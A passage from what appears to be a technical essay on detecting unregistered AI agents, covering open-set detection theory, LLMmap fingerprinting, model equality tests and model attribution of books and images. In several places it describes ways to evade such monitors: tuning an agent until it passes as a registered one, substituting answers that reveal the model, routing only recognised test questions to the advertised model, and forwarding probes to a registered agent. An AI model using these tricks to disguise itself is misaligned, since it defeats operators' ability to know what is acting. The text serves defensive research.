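For the three generators with labelled images, AUROC stayed between 0.987 and 0.996. The improvement on the hard generators persisted when about half of the unlabelled images came from DALL·E 3, and when the labelled set grew to thousands of images per generator. Adding more unlabelled images helped moderately, with diminishing returns. Relaxing the limit on the labelled loss improved results further on the hard generators but slightly worsened them on some others.

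Thieu and colleagues describe the three hard generators as unseen, but the unlabelled mix contained 67 images from each, which makes them known unknowns. The average gain of 0.023 therefore measures the benefit of training on a generator's images without labels. That benefit is useful to a marketplace, whose traffic will often contain an unregistered agent's sessions before anyone identifies the agent, but it isn't evidence about a generator released after training. Thieu and colleagues accept that the overlap may explain part of the gain, and that the method depends on varied unlabelled data. They did not test deliberate disguise.

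### When the test unknowns are different

Bisgin and colleagues scored each method twice, on new images from the kinds of unknown used in training and on kinds it had never seen. In one test, the known classes and the known unknowns were different breeds of dog, while the unseen unknowns were other four-legged animals. These are the AUROCs for a threshold on the top probability:

| Training | Kinds seen in training | Kinds not seen in training |
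|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| "Other" class | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Entropic open-set loss | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Without exposure to unknowns in training, unfamiliar dogs were harder to reject than other animals. After training on dogs, the other animals were harder to reject. The "other" class improved rejection by 0.16 on the kinds seen in training and not at all on the rest, where the entropic loss kept part of its gain. In the easiest test, where the unseen unknowns were nothing like dogs, the entropic loss raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.97, while the "other" class again made almost no difference.

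The "other" class did far better in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026). The known classes were four apple leaf diseases and healthy leaves, and the known unknowns were 1,600 assorted photographs. The "other" class reached an AUROC of 0.999 or higher on each of three separate test collections, of cars, textures and flowers. Outlier exposure, trained on the same photographs, scored between 0.83 and 0.93. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* leaves the "other" class out of its ranking as an approximate upper bound, because it trained on labelled unknowns, but outlier exposure trained on them too. A likelier explanation for the gap is that apple leaves form a narrow group, so the network can learn where the group ends from almost any photograph of something else. The marketplace's sixteen agents are hardly such a group, because many outsiders run the same models.

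Exposure to known anomalies can also make a detector worse at finding other kinds. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors that also saw one kind of anomaly. On records of mobile radio use, training on a kind of misuse that resembled normal use raised detection of that kind and a similar one from almost 0 to over 93%, but detection of two dissimilar kinds fell by more than 50%. When the training anomaly was very different from normal data, detection of the other kinds fell only slightly. On images of clothing, training on a mix of two anomalies improved overall performance, but detection of trousers still got worse.

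In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), a detector trained only on blue anomalies learned to detect blue and failed on other colours. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure helped on most image benchmarks but not on handwritten digits.

Newer work has not solved the problem. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests standard outlier exposure with 100 known classes and 800 others from the same photo collection as outliers. AUROC was 0.86, but when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of known images, the detector also accepted 69% of unknown ones. The paper's own method reduced this to 64% but also lowered AUROC to 0.81.

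### Four outside agents

Suppose the marketplace trains its detector on four outside agents, the same number that researchers used to develop a detector for coding agents. Each outside agent runs a model from the same family (a line of related models from one developer) as one of the registered agents. For example, the model run by one of the four, outsider W, is from the same family as agent 4's. How will the detector handle three newcomers?

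The first newcomer runs a newer model from the same family as those of agent 4 and outsider W. In training, the detector could not use habits common to the whole family to tell those two apart, so it had to rely on other differences, such as the harness or the model version. It will probably reject the newcomer if the newcomer uses W's harness, but may well accept it if its harness is like agent 4's. The detector may also start rejecting agent 4, which is registered, if it learned to recognize W by its model version and agent 4's operator upgrades to that version.

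The four examples offer little guidance about an agent from a new developer, which may fall on either side of the boundaries the detector has learned. Because these four outsiders resemble enrolled agents, training on them may make the detector worse at catching agents that are unlike them. Ye and colleagues found that anomalies close to the normal data did the most harm to the detection of dissimilar ones. The marketplace could keep a separate distance test and reject any session that fails either test, but it would then reject more enrolled sessions too.

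An agent tuned to resemble agent 7 is the hardest of the three to detect. None of the four outsiders was imitating another agent, so the detector was trained on no examples of imitation. It will catch this agent only if the imitator has failed to copy some habit that separates agent 7 from the four. Adding past imitations to the training data may help the detector catch the next clumsy attempt. But an operator who can open new sessions and see which ones get through can keep adjusting the agent until it passes.

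### How alike are old and new outsiders?

There is a good practical case for training on known unknowns. Agents often share models and tools, so a new outsider may combine ones that already appear in the training examples. The marketplace can also update these examples as it identifies more outsiders. Examples can be useful even if they resemble the known classes. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that synthetic outliers close to the known classes helped more than ordinary photographs of other classes, which helped more than images of house numbers. On a separate set of test images, all three gave better results than training without outliers.

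A detector trained on known unknowns may score well mostly because the test unknowns resemble them. WOODS let through 0.5% of house-number images in one experiment and 72% in another, and the main difference was what the unlabelled mix contained. A marketplace that saw only the first figure would badly overestimate its protection against a new developer's agent. No detector can work well against every possible unknown, so any score needs a description of the unknowns used to produce it.

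For agents, the usual random split of sessions is a poor test because it puts sessions from the same outsider in both training and test data. Holding out whole agents is better, but other agents from the same family may remain in the training data. Holding out whole families is stricter. The ImageNet protocols do something similar, using a category hierarchy to separate known, negative and unknown classes. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise draws training outliers and test unknowns from different groups of datasets, to keep information about the test out of training.

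Suppose the marketplace has sessions from twenty outside agents in five families. It could train on three families, use the fourth to set thresholds and weights such as $\lambda$, and test on the fifth, then rotate until it has tested on each family once. Tuning needs its own family because choosing a threshold on the test family would leak information about that family into the detector. Five families are a small sample even with this rotation, and the marketplace should publish all five results, not just their average. It should also state which of the five families have a member among the enrolled agents, because those results measure detection of siblings and only the others measure detection of agents from new developers. Harnesses should be held out in the same way, or a detector that recognises a familiar harness will seem to recognise unfamiliar models.

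Even when whole families are held out, the training and test agents come from the same period. Thieu and colleagues point out that any fixed dataset of generators will go out of date, as will any set of agents. The marketplace can test for this by freezing the detector and its thresholds on a set date, then scoring it only on agents released afterwards. If it retrains every month, the relevant score is the one from the first month after each freeze. The cut-off date must also apply to unlabelled traffic, because developers may try out a new agent on live sites before they announce it.

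## What cannot be learned from the registered agents alone

Some limits on detection apply even to an observer with perfect information and no opponent. Imagine an observer who knows exactly how often an enrolled agent produces every possible session, and knows the same about one particular outsider. Call these two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$. A detector is then a set $R$ of sessions to reject. Its false rejection rate is $P(R)$, and its detection rate is $Q(R)$, the share of the outsider's sessions that it rejects. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability on any set of sessions:

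$$d = \max_A |Q(A)-P(A)| = 1-\int \min(p(x),q(x))\,dx$$

Since $R$ is one such set, $Q(R) \leq P(R) + d$. If the distance is 0.2 and the detector may reject 5% of the enrolled agent's sessions, it can reject at most 25% of the outsider's. Its AUROC can't exceed 0.68. If half of all sessions come from the outsider, the detector will misclassify at least 40% of all sessions.

Many pairs of agents are even harder to tell apart. An outsider whose pauses average 3.25 seconds, with the same spread as the slow agent's, is at a distance of about 0.2 from it. The best possible test rejects the longest pauses, and at a 5% false rejection rate it catches only 13% of the outsider's sessions. Better processing can't raise this limit. Any set of feature values corresponds to a set of sessions, so computing a fingerprint can reduce the distance but never increase it.

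### When more sessions help

More data can raise the limit. If the observer can link $n$ sessions to one visitor, and the sessions are independent, the distance $d_n$ between the two sources' batches of sessions satisfies

$$1-(1-d^2)^{n/2} \;\leq\; d_n \;\leq\; 1-(1-d)^n$$

The upper bound comes from the overlap between the two sources. At a distance of 0.2, they share 80% of their probability, so each session has an 80% chance of coming from the shared part, which is identical for both. The chance that all ten sessions come from the shared part is 11%, so $d_{10}$ is at most 0.89. The lower bound uses the integral of $\sqrt{pq}$, which is at most $\sqrt{1-d^2}$ for one session. For several sessions, the integral is the product of the single-session values, so 150 sessions are enough to bring the distance above 0.95 for any pair that starts at 0.2.

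The pause example needs fewer sessions. A test on the average pause catches 47% of such outsiders after ten sessions and 97% after fifty, still with a 5% false rejection rate. But for an exact copy, $P$ equals $Q$ and both bounds are 0 for every $n$, so more sessions don't help.

### Knowing the enrolled agents perfectly

The best test for a given pair uses the density ratio from Franc and colleagues' rule, which requires knowing $Q$. Without $Q$, an observer has to choose a score without knowing whether it suits the unregistered agents that appear.

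In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider tests that judge one sample at a time by a score that many different samples share. They prove that for every such score there is some outsider against which the test does no better than guessing, even if the observer knows $P$ exactly. They construct this outsider by keeping the distribution of scores the same while changing which samples occur at each score.

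One of their examples also applies to agents. Suppose agent 7's pauses and scroll times vary independently around their averages, and the detector measures distance from those averages. An outsider has the same averages and spread, but in any session its pauses and scroll times are either both long or both short. Each distance is equally common for the outsider and agent 7, so a cut-off that rejects 5% of agent 7's sessions also rejects 5% of the outsider's. Pooling the distances from many sessions doesn't help the detector tell them apart.

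A test for whether the two deviations match would soon catch this outsider, because agent 7 produces ten matching sessions in a row only once in 1,024 tries. The distance test would easily catch an outsider whose pauses and scrolls vary independently but ten times as widely as agent 7's, while the matching test would miss it. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise finds that different assumptions about the unknowns lead to different detection features.

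A popular score is the probability density of the sample under a generative model, which is trained to produce data like the known examples. Surprisingly, this score failed for models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. They gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs of the kind they had trained on.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed an explanation that a biased coin can illustrate. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nearly every real sequence has about 750 heads. A typicality test therefore rejects samples with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density.

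Zhang and colleagues object that the set of typical sequences is an arbitrary choice, since replacing one ordinary sequence in it with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size that is slightly more probable. They blame errors in the models instead, and show how small those errors can be. If the known data are spread evenly over a million possible samples and the unknown data over 10,000 others, a model that wrongly moves just over 1% of its probability from the first group to the second will give every unknown sample a higher probability than any known one, although it fits the known data almost perfectly.

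Conversely, a less accurate model of the known source can be better at detecting unknowns. In one experiment, the researchers used an existing image generator as the known source, so they knew its exact densities, and celebrity photographs as the unknowns. Detection using the exact densities gave an AUROC of 0.96, while using an imperfect copy of the generator gave 0.98.

A more basic problem is that density depends on the units, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If the marketplace replaces each pause with its percentile among the slow agent's pauses, it loses no information, but the slow agent's density becomes 1 everywhere. The 9-second session then falls just below the 100th percentile, with the same density as a typical session. Zhang and colleagues, replying to an earlier version, point out that a sample the known source could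 never produce has a density of zero in any units. Their point supports using density only where the two sources don't overlap at all.

### Learning from samples

A real observer doesn't know $P$ either, and has only a finite number of enrolled sessions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study when more samples make up for this. They consider a family of situations, each pairing some enrolled sources with some outsiders. Detection is learnable over the family if an algorithm that trains only on enrolled samples performs ever closer to the best rule available to it as it gets more samples, at a rate that holds for every situation in the family. Learnable detection can still be imperfect, because the best available rule may make errors.

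No method can learn to detect unregistered agents in every possible situation from samples of registered agents alone. This holds for any set of detection rules, unless all the rules split known from unknown in the same way. Overlap between the behavior of registered and unregistered agents is enough to cause the failure, because the best rule then depends on how common unregistered agents are, and samples from registered agents contain no information about that.

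In the extreme case, $P$ equals $Q$. The best rule then accepts everything if 10% of sessions come from outsiders and rejects everything if 90% do, and is wrong 10% of the time in either case. Any single rule's error rates in these two situations add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The training data are the same in both, so they can't determine which rule the algorithm should return.

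Ruling out overlap between an enrolled agent's behavior and an outsider's is of limited help. Suppose an enrolled agent's pauses all last less than a second and the marketplace times them to the microsecond, which gives a million possible lengths. The agent uses all but one of these equally often, and an outsider uses only the remaining one. An observer who knew the outsider's length could always tell the two apart.

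After 10,000 training sessions, though, the marketplace has seen at most 1% of the lengths. If it accepts only those, it rejects about 99% of the agent's new sessions, and if it accepts others too, it can't tell which one to leave out. It would need about 14 million sessions, on average, to see every length the agent uses. A finer timer would raise this number, and no finite sample would be enough if there were infinitely many possible lengths.

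The example agrees with a result that Fang and colleagues prove for detectors built from fully connected neural networks. If the only assumption is that known and unknown data don't overlap, detection is learnable with a large enough network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A computer can record only finitely many different sessions, but the number is so large that the guarantee has little practical value.

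Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Under uniform learnability, the observer can calculate in advance a number of samples that is enough for every situation in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, some finite number is enough in each situation, but it depends on the sources, and no single number is enough for every situation.

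Their no-free-lunch theorem rules out the uniform guarantee for very flexible families. It applies if the family contains arbitrarily large sets of sessions that can be split between enrolled agents and outsiders in every possible way, and each source can spread its probability in any way over the sessions it produces. As with the timer, whatever number of samples the observer fixes in advance, there is a much larger set of sessions, most of which haven't appeared. The samples contain no information about whether the missing sessions belong to enrolled agents or outsiders.

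Garov and Chaudhuri also work out which extra assumptions restore a guarantee. The assumption that enrolled and outside sessions don't overlap applies to every row of the table.

| Further assumption | Non-uniform guarantee | Uniform guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap separates the two | Yes | If enrolled behaviour also stays within a range of known size |
| Either side's probability density changes smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Yes | If enrolled behaviour also stays within a range of known size |
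| Anything between two possible enrolled sessions is also a possible enrolled session | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
| The same, and enrolled sessions follow a probability density, so none pile up on the edge of the region | Yes | No, with two or more features |

The detectors behind the positive results accept a session only if the assumptions rule out an outsider. With a known gap of half a second, for instance, the marketplace could accept any pause within half a second of a training example. The accepted region grows as samples accumulate but never includes an outsider's session.

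Fang and colleagues give a more general condition for when the enrolled data could follow only a finite number of distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule is close to the best possible both at accepting the enrolled data and at rejecting each outsider that might appear with them. So the observer has to limit the possible outsiders to those that one rule can handle. Fang and colleagues find that detection can be learnable when outsiders are clearly separate from the enrolled data, but they leave a theory for outsiders similar to the enrolled data as an open question. An unregistered agent that runs on the same model as agent 4 is an outsider of the similar kind.

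### What a classifier's features leave out

Most detectors in use measure either distance in a trained classifier's internal features or the classifier's uncertainty about labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that neither quantity measures whether an input comes from a known source. An unknown source can produce inputs with ordinary features, and some inputs from known sources are hard to label.

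In the paper's clearest example, a network learned to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and then had to detect dogs as unknown. Nothing in its training required it to separate cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. Detection using Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

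Photographs of cats and dogs differ enough that a network trained on both can separate them, so the total variation limit does not explain this failure. The classifier discarded the difference because it was useless for the training task. A classifier trained on the marketplace's sixteen agents could likewise discard the habit that would reveal a seventeenth.

To measure how much information features lose, the researchers took four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on their features for both known and unknown images. They then tested it on new images from the same sources. Even the oracle couldn't fully separate known images from the harder unknowns. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear oracle might do better, but an ordinary detector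 has far less information than this oracle had.

A second oracle experiment kept Mahalanobis distance but used the unknown images to choose which directions in feature space to measure. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average, so the features already contained much of the useful information, but irrelevant features obscured it. However, the 32 directions that worked best for one set of unknowns made detection significantly worse for textures and for photographs of plants and animals.

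Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is unknown, because networks can be uncertain about known data and confident about unknown data. Some known ImageNet photographs show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Networks were uncertain about these, and uncertainty scores separated them from unknown categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks also confidently labelled pictures of striped textures, which were unknown, and detection was close to chance. Across 14 models and three sets of unknowns, a cut-off on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of unknown ones on average.

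The result for text was even worse. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own kind of data. At a cut-off that accepted 95% of known examples, the uncertainty scores also accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions, about as many as a random score would, and 83% to 88% of pairs based on Wikipedia questions.

The researchers then tested the usual remedies. Outlier exposure helped on most benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently collected images of the known classes. In the marketplace, outlier exposure could make agent 12 harder to recognise when it negotiates in Portuguese.

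Adding an "unseen" class worked only for unknowns that resembled the examples used to train that class. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It put bottles and cans in that class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Larger models helped. On unknown categories similar to the known ones, the top-probability rule accepted 77% of unknowns with a standard mid-sized network and 56% with the largest model in the comparison, which was trained on internet-scale data. But even with the largest model's features, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95. Combining distance with uncertainty gave no consistent gain. Estimating uncertainty in the network's parameters became less useful as the amount of known data grew, because more data reduces this uncertainty without providing information about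 unknown categories.

The paper overstates its evidence when it calls the whole approach fundamentally flawed. A score that measures the wrong quantity can still correlate with the right one, as Vaze and colleagues found on ImageNet, and most of these detectors did better than chance. The experiments do show that the correlation can vanish for a particular outsider, with no sign of this in the enrolled data.

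### Assumptions about real agents

Garov and Chaudhuri have a good reply to the impossibility theorems, including their own. The theorems allow an adversary to choose the worst situation in the family, but nobody picks the unknowns in a typical benchmark to defeat a particular detector. Garov and Chaudhuri expect more positive results for average cases, and suggest that judging unlabelled samples in batches may also help. A hobbyist's shopping agent is very unlikely to differ from agent 7 by only one microsecond. So detection may well work if certain assumptions about real agents hold, and the marketplace can test most of those assumptions.

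The most basic assumption is that outside agents behave differently enough from enrolled agents to be detected. To test this, the marketplace can run some outside agents itself and train a classifier to distinguish their sessions from those of enrolled agents. If the classifier rejects 70% of new outside sessions and 5% of new enrolled ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions of sessions is at least 0.65, apart from sampling error. A poor result is harder to interpret, because either the agents behave alike or the classifier is weak.

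The detector's features must also preserve the difference. To check this, the marketplace could repeat the oracle experiment on agents. It would train the features without one outside agent, freeze them, and then fit a simple classifier to labelled sessions from that agent. If the simple classifier succeeds where the distance score fails, the score needs replacing. If both fail but a classifier trained on the raw sessions succeeds, the features have probably lost the difference.

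The most valuable assumption would be that outside behaviour always differs from enrolled behaviour by some minimum amount, but no amount of data can confirm it. Zhang and colleagues consider even the weaker assumption that the two never overlap untestable. The marketplace can measure how close any outside session has come to an enrolled one, but the next outside session may come closer. A single outside session that exactly matches an enrolled one would disprove the assumption.

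Enrolled agents must keep behaving as they did when the marketplace collected its samples. The marketplace can keep checking this using sessions signed with an agent's key, as long as nobody has stolen the key. If the detector was set to reject 5% of agent 3's sessions and now rejects 20% of the signed ones, agent 3 has probably changed, or its users have started giving it different work.

Pooling sessions requires them to be roughly independent, which can be tested on enrolled agents. If the detector rejects 5% of an agent's sessions independently, it should reject two in a row about 0.25% of the time. If it actually rejects two in a row 3% of the time, the second result mostly repeats the first, and pooling ten or fifty sessions will help much less than calculated.

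The average-case reply also assumes that operators don't adapt to the detector. An operator who keeps adjusting an agent until it passes as agent 7 is searching for the kind of outsider that the theorems describe. The marketplace can pay a team to attempt this and count how many tries it needs. A quick success disproves the assumption, but a failure may only mean that the team was less skilled or patient than a real attacker.

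## Recognising unknown models from what they write

Researchers have tested unknown-source detection for AI systems mainly on text, and mainly to identify the model that wrote it. For a registry of products, failing to match any registered agent's model is stronger evidence than matching one. If a visitor's messages match the model behind agent 4, the visitor could be agent 4 or any other agent that runs the same model. If they match none of the models behind the sixteen registered agents, the visitor is probably unregistered, unless a registered agent has changed its model or is doing unfamiliar work.

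### What gives a model away

Models differ in the phrases they use most, how they word refusals, which language they answer in when a question mixes several, and what they say about themselves. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that models from Upstage and OpenChat identified themselves as OpenAI products, which is usually a sign of training on text written by OpenAI's models. A false answer is still a good fingerprint if one model gives it consistently and others don't.

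An observer can passively read whatever an agent writes, or send it questions chosen to bring out differences between models. Passive reading doesn't alert the operator, but two models may describe the same used laptop in much the same words. Each answer to a chosen question gives more information. In a closed-set test by Pasquini and colleagues, answers to eight chosen questions identified the model 95% of the time, while reaching 90% with random everyday tasks, such as summarising a paragraph, took many more answers. Those tasks also came from a fixed set that the classifier had trained on, so reading an ordinary negotiation would probably work less well.

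### How LLMmap works

LLMmap looks for questions whose answers vary between models but stay much the same when one model runs under different instructions. Let $v(q)$ be the answer of model $v$ to question $q$, let $s$ and $s'$ be two ways of setting the model up, and let $d$ measure how different two answers are. A good question makes the first of these averages large and the second small:

$$E_{v,v'}\left[d(v(q),\,v'(q))\right] \qquad\qquad E_{s,s'}\left[d(s(v(q)),\,s'(v(q)))\right]$$

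The method has five steps:

1. Collect about 50 candidate questions. Some ask about the model's training or its maker, some make requests that most models refuse, some raise controversial topics on which models have a standard answer, and some are malformed, such as a greeting in several languages.
2. Add questions to the test one at a time, always choosing the one that raises accuracy most, until there are eight.
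3. Put the eight questions to 42 models, each under 75 different set-ups. These vary the standing instructions, the randomness of the output and whether the model also receives retrieved documents.
4. Convert each question and answer into numbers with an existing language model, and train a small network to combine the eight pairs into one list of 384 numbers.
5. For closed-set use, add a final layer that picks one of the 42 models. For open-set use, train the network to give similar lists to answers from the same model and different lists to answers from different models, then store each model's average list as its signature.

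The open-set version of LLMmap can add a new model without retraining. The observer asks the model the eight questions and stores the resulting signature. To identify an unknown model, LLMmap computes its signature and returns the stored model whose signature is closest.

That last step always returns a name, so two of the results that Pasquini and colleagues call open-set are closed-set identification in the sense used here. The correct signature was in the database every time. Only the last test in this table included models without a signature:

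| Test | Did the network train on the model? | Was its signature stored? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set classifier | Yes | Not needed | 95% |
| Signature matching | Yes | Yes | 91% |
| Signature matching, new model | No | Yes | 81% |
| Detecting a missing signature | No | In half the cases | 82% |

The last figure is a much weaker result than the similar one above it, because guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no question but only about 2% when choosing among 42 models.

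The researchers ran this test on ten models that had not been used to build LLMmap. They first considered a cut-off on the distance to the nearest signature, but typical distances varied too much between models. So they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on six statistics of the visitor's distances to all the signatures, including their mean, minimum and variance. Cohort normalisation in biometrics also judges a match by comparing the sample with other people's.

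The 82% combines two kinds of error: accepting unknown models and rejecting enrolled ones. A detector that accepts 5% of unknown models and rejects 30% of enrolled ones would score about the same as one that accepts 30% and rejects 5%, but the two would affect a marketplace very differently. Ten models is also a small sample, and those models are now old.

An agent's operator can also weaken LLMmap by interfering with the answers. Closed-set accuracy fell by more than half when an application detected answers that named the model or refused a request and replaced them with answers from randomly chosen models. Switching to other types of question largely restored accuracy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, warn that fingerprints built on direct questions may not transfer to coding agents, whose harness affects both what the model reads and what it writes.

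### Testing for the same distribution

A visitor that claims to run a particular model gives the marketplace an easier question: do its answers follow the same distribution as that model's? Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, send the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the service under test. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of answers, and $k(y,y')$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same character, the difference between them is

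$$\text{MMD} = E_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + E_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2E_{y \sim P,\,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, apart from sampling error. To judge whether an observed difference is more than sampling error, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

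With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, this test detected every swap among 13 models except those within Meta's Llama family. It detected an 8-billion-parameter Llama substituted for the 70-billion-parameter version about 75% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the test showed that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published.

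A newer test, from Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, uses multiple-choice questions like the one about rainbow colours. Suppose the trusted model chose blue 700 times out of 1,000 and red the other 300 times, while the service chose each colour 25 times out of 50. A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.003 for a gap this large. The method combines the p-values $p_1, \dots, p_J$ from $J$ questions as follows:

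$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to this sum, while a very small one adds a great deal. If four other questions each give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.014, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. So one revealing question is enough, even if the others don't distinguish the two models.

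Miao and colleagues tried all 240 possible swaps among 16 recent models, with five questions and 50 answers to each. The evidence was strong for nearly every pair, including pairs from the same family. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test was right over 99.5% of the time, and a test cost less than five cents. However, each accuracy figure averages 16 cases, only one of which involved no swap, so it mostly measures how well the test catches swaps. A 5% rate of false alarms would lower it by only 0.3 points.

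A test can also reject a model that hasn't been swapped if the provider has changed the standing instructions or sampling settings, or added a search tool. In the 2024 audit, one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied, which a lower randomness setting could explain. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose such settings differently and usually don't document them, so a comparison with a single reference copy flags these choices as substitution. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing each service with two versions of the model, at different numerical precision, and rejecting it only if it differed from both, though this also makes real swaps harder to detect. The problem is worse for agents because every operator writes its own instructions.

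A rejection doesn't identify the true source either. Miao and colleagues offer a second step that finds which model on a candidate list best explains the answers, but this is again closed-set identification.

Another kind of test, described in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), needs full access to the reference model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, then checks how the service's words rank among the reference model's probabilities. A marketplace could run this test only for registered agents whose models are public.

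The marketplace can use equality tests in the same way as conformal p-values, returning "unknown" only when the tests against all sixteen enrolled agents reject. The same replies can be used for all sixteen comparisons, but the tests assume hundreds of independent replies. A service that sells access to a model will provide them. A shopping agent may remember earlier questions, so its replies may not be independent, and its operator has little reason to pay for 250 replies about colours.

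Miao and colleagues note that a dishonest service can also evade the test by recognising test questions and sending only those to the model it advertises. An outsider could similarly forward the marketplace's questions to agent 7 and return its replies. The test result would be correct, since agent 7 wrote the replies, but a different agent would be doing the trading.

### Books by a missing model

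*MULTIGHOSTBENCH* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on models absent from training, using 928 computer-written books in six languages. Five models wrote the books: two versions of Gemini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss. The researchers trained each detector on books by four of the models and tested it on books by the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The detector could answer "unknown" if its confidence fell below a threshold set on separate books.

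A detector that counts short sequences of characters and words (n-grams) behaved very differently from one based on XLM-RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on text in many languages. The table gives their macro-F1 scores after training on 10 to 30 books per model. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives every model equal weight.

| Language | N-grams, enrolled models | N-grams, missing model | XLM-RoBERTa, enrolled models | XLM-RoBERTa, missing model |
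|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| German | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Italian | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Spanish | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

XLM-RoBERTa was nearly perfect at identifying text from the models it was trained on, but poor at rejecting text from the one model left out. In English and Italian, it had been better at rejecting left-out models after training on only one to five books per model. Greco and colleagues suggest that the extra training made it overconfident. This is another exception to the rule that classifiers that are better at identifying known models are also better at rejecting unknown ones.

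A high score on missing models doesn't by itself show that the n-gram detector works, because those tests contained only books by the missing model, and a detector that rejected everything would have scored 1.00. Its scores on enrolled models show that it didn't reject everything, but adding the threshold lowered its German score on those models from 1.00 to 0.80. The detector also needed plenty of data in some languages. With one to five books per model, its score on missing models was 0.97 in Spanish but only 0.06 in Italian and 0.04 in Russian. With more books, the Russian score rose to 0.73, the lowest of the six languages.

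A change of language can make a known model look unknown. Greco and colleagues trained the n-gram detector on Italian books and tested it on Spanish ones by the same models. It could still tell the models apart, scoring 0.96 when it had to name one. With the threshold in place, it scored 0 because its confidence had dropped so far that it rejected every text. XLM-RoBERTa scored 0.98 on the same test with its threshold, but it did less well with more distant languages. A version trained on English scored 0.33 on Chinese.

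After training on Italian, the n-gram detector rejected text from models left out of training and text in Spanish, while XLM-RoBERTa tended to accept both. Neither could tell an unfamiliar model from a familiar one writing in an unfamiliar language, which the marketplace needs to do when agent 12 starts negotiating in Portuguese. The marketplace could set a separate threshold for each language, but only if it had samples of its enrolled agents writing in that language.

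These books averaged about 59,000 words, more than a hundred times the length of the blog excerpts used to test the impostors method. Most earlier collections for attributing text to models use passages of under about 500 words, which is closer to what an agent writes in a negotiation, but few of them include tests with text from models missing from the candidates. An earlier set of 325 books by ten models did include such tests, but only in English. It is therefore still largely unknown how well an observer can tell that a few short messages come from an unknown model, and the book results probably overstate it.

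### A comparison with images

Attribution works better on images. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) describes a method that cuts each image into 64-by-64-pixel squares, classifies every square with a small network and averages the results. In closed-set tests, the method identified the right generator for 98.9% of images from 25 generators and 95.0% of images from another set of 27.

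The open-set test used five random splits of the 27 generators into 17 known and 10 unseen. The network rejected an image if the score for its top class wasn't far enough above the next highest. The area under the OSCR curve averaged 0.875. Perfect rejection would have scored only about 0.96, because the network misclassified about 4% of the known images even without rejection. The method came fairly close to that limit without using any examples from generators outside the known set.

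The network relies on faint local traces that the generating process leaves in an image, and one of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 256 squares in which to find them. A 50-word message offers far less evidence, and an operator can have another model reword it before sending.

Even with that advantage, rejection was weakest for fine-tuned variants of known generators. The network confidently assigned their images to a known relative.

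### Descendants of registered models

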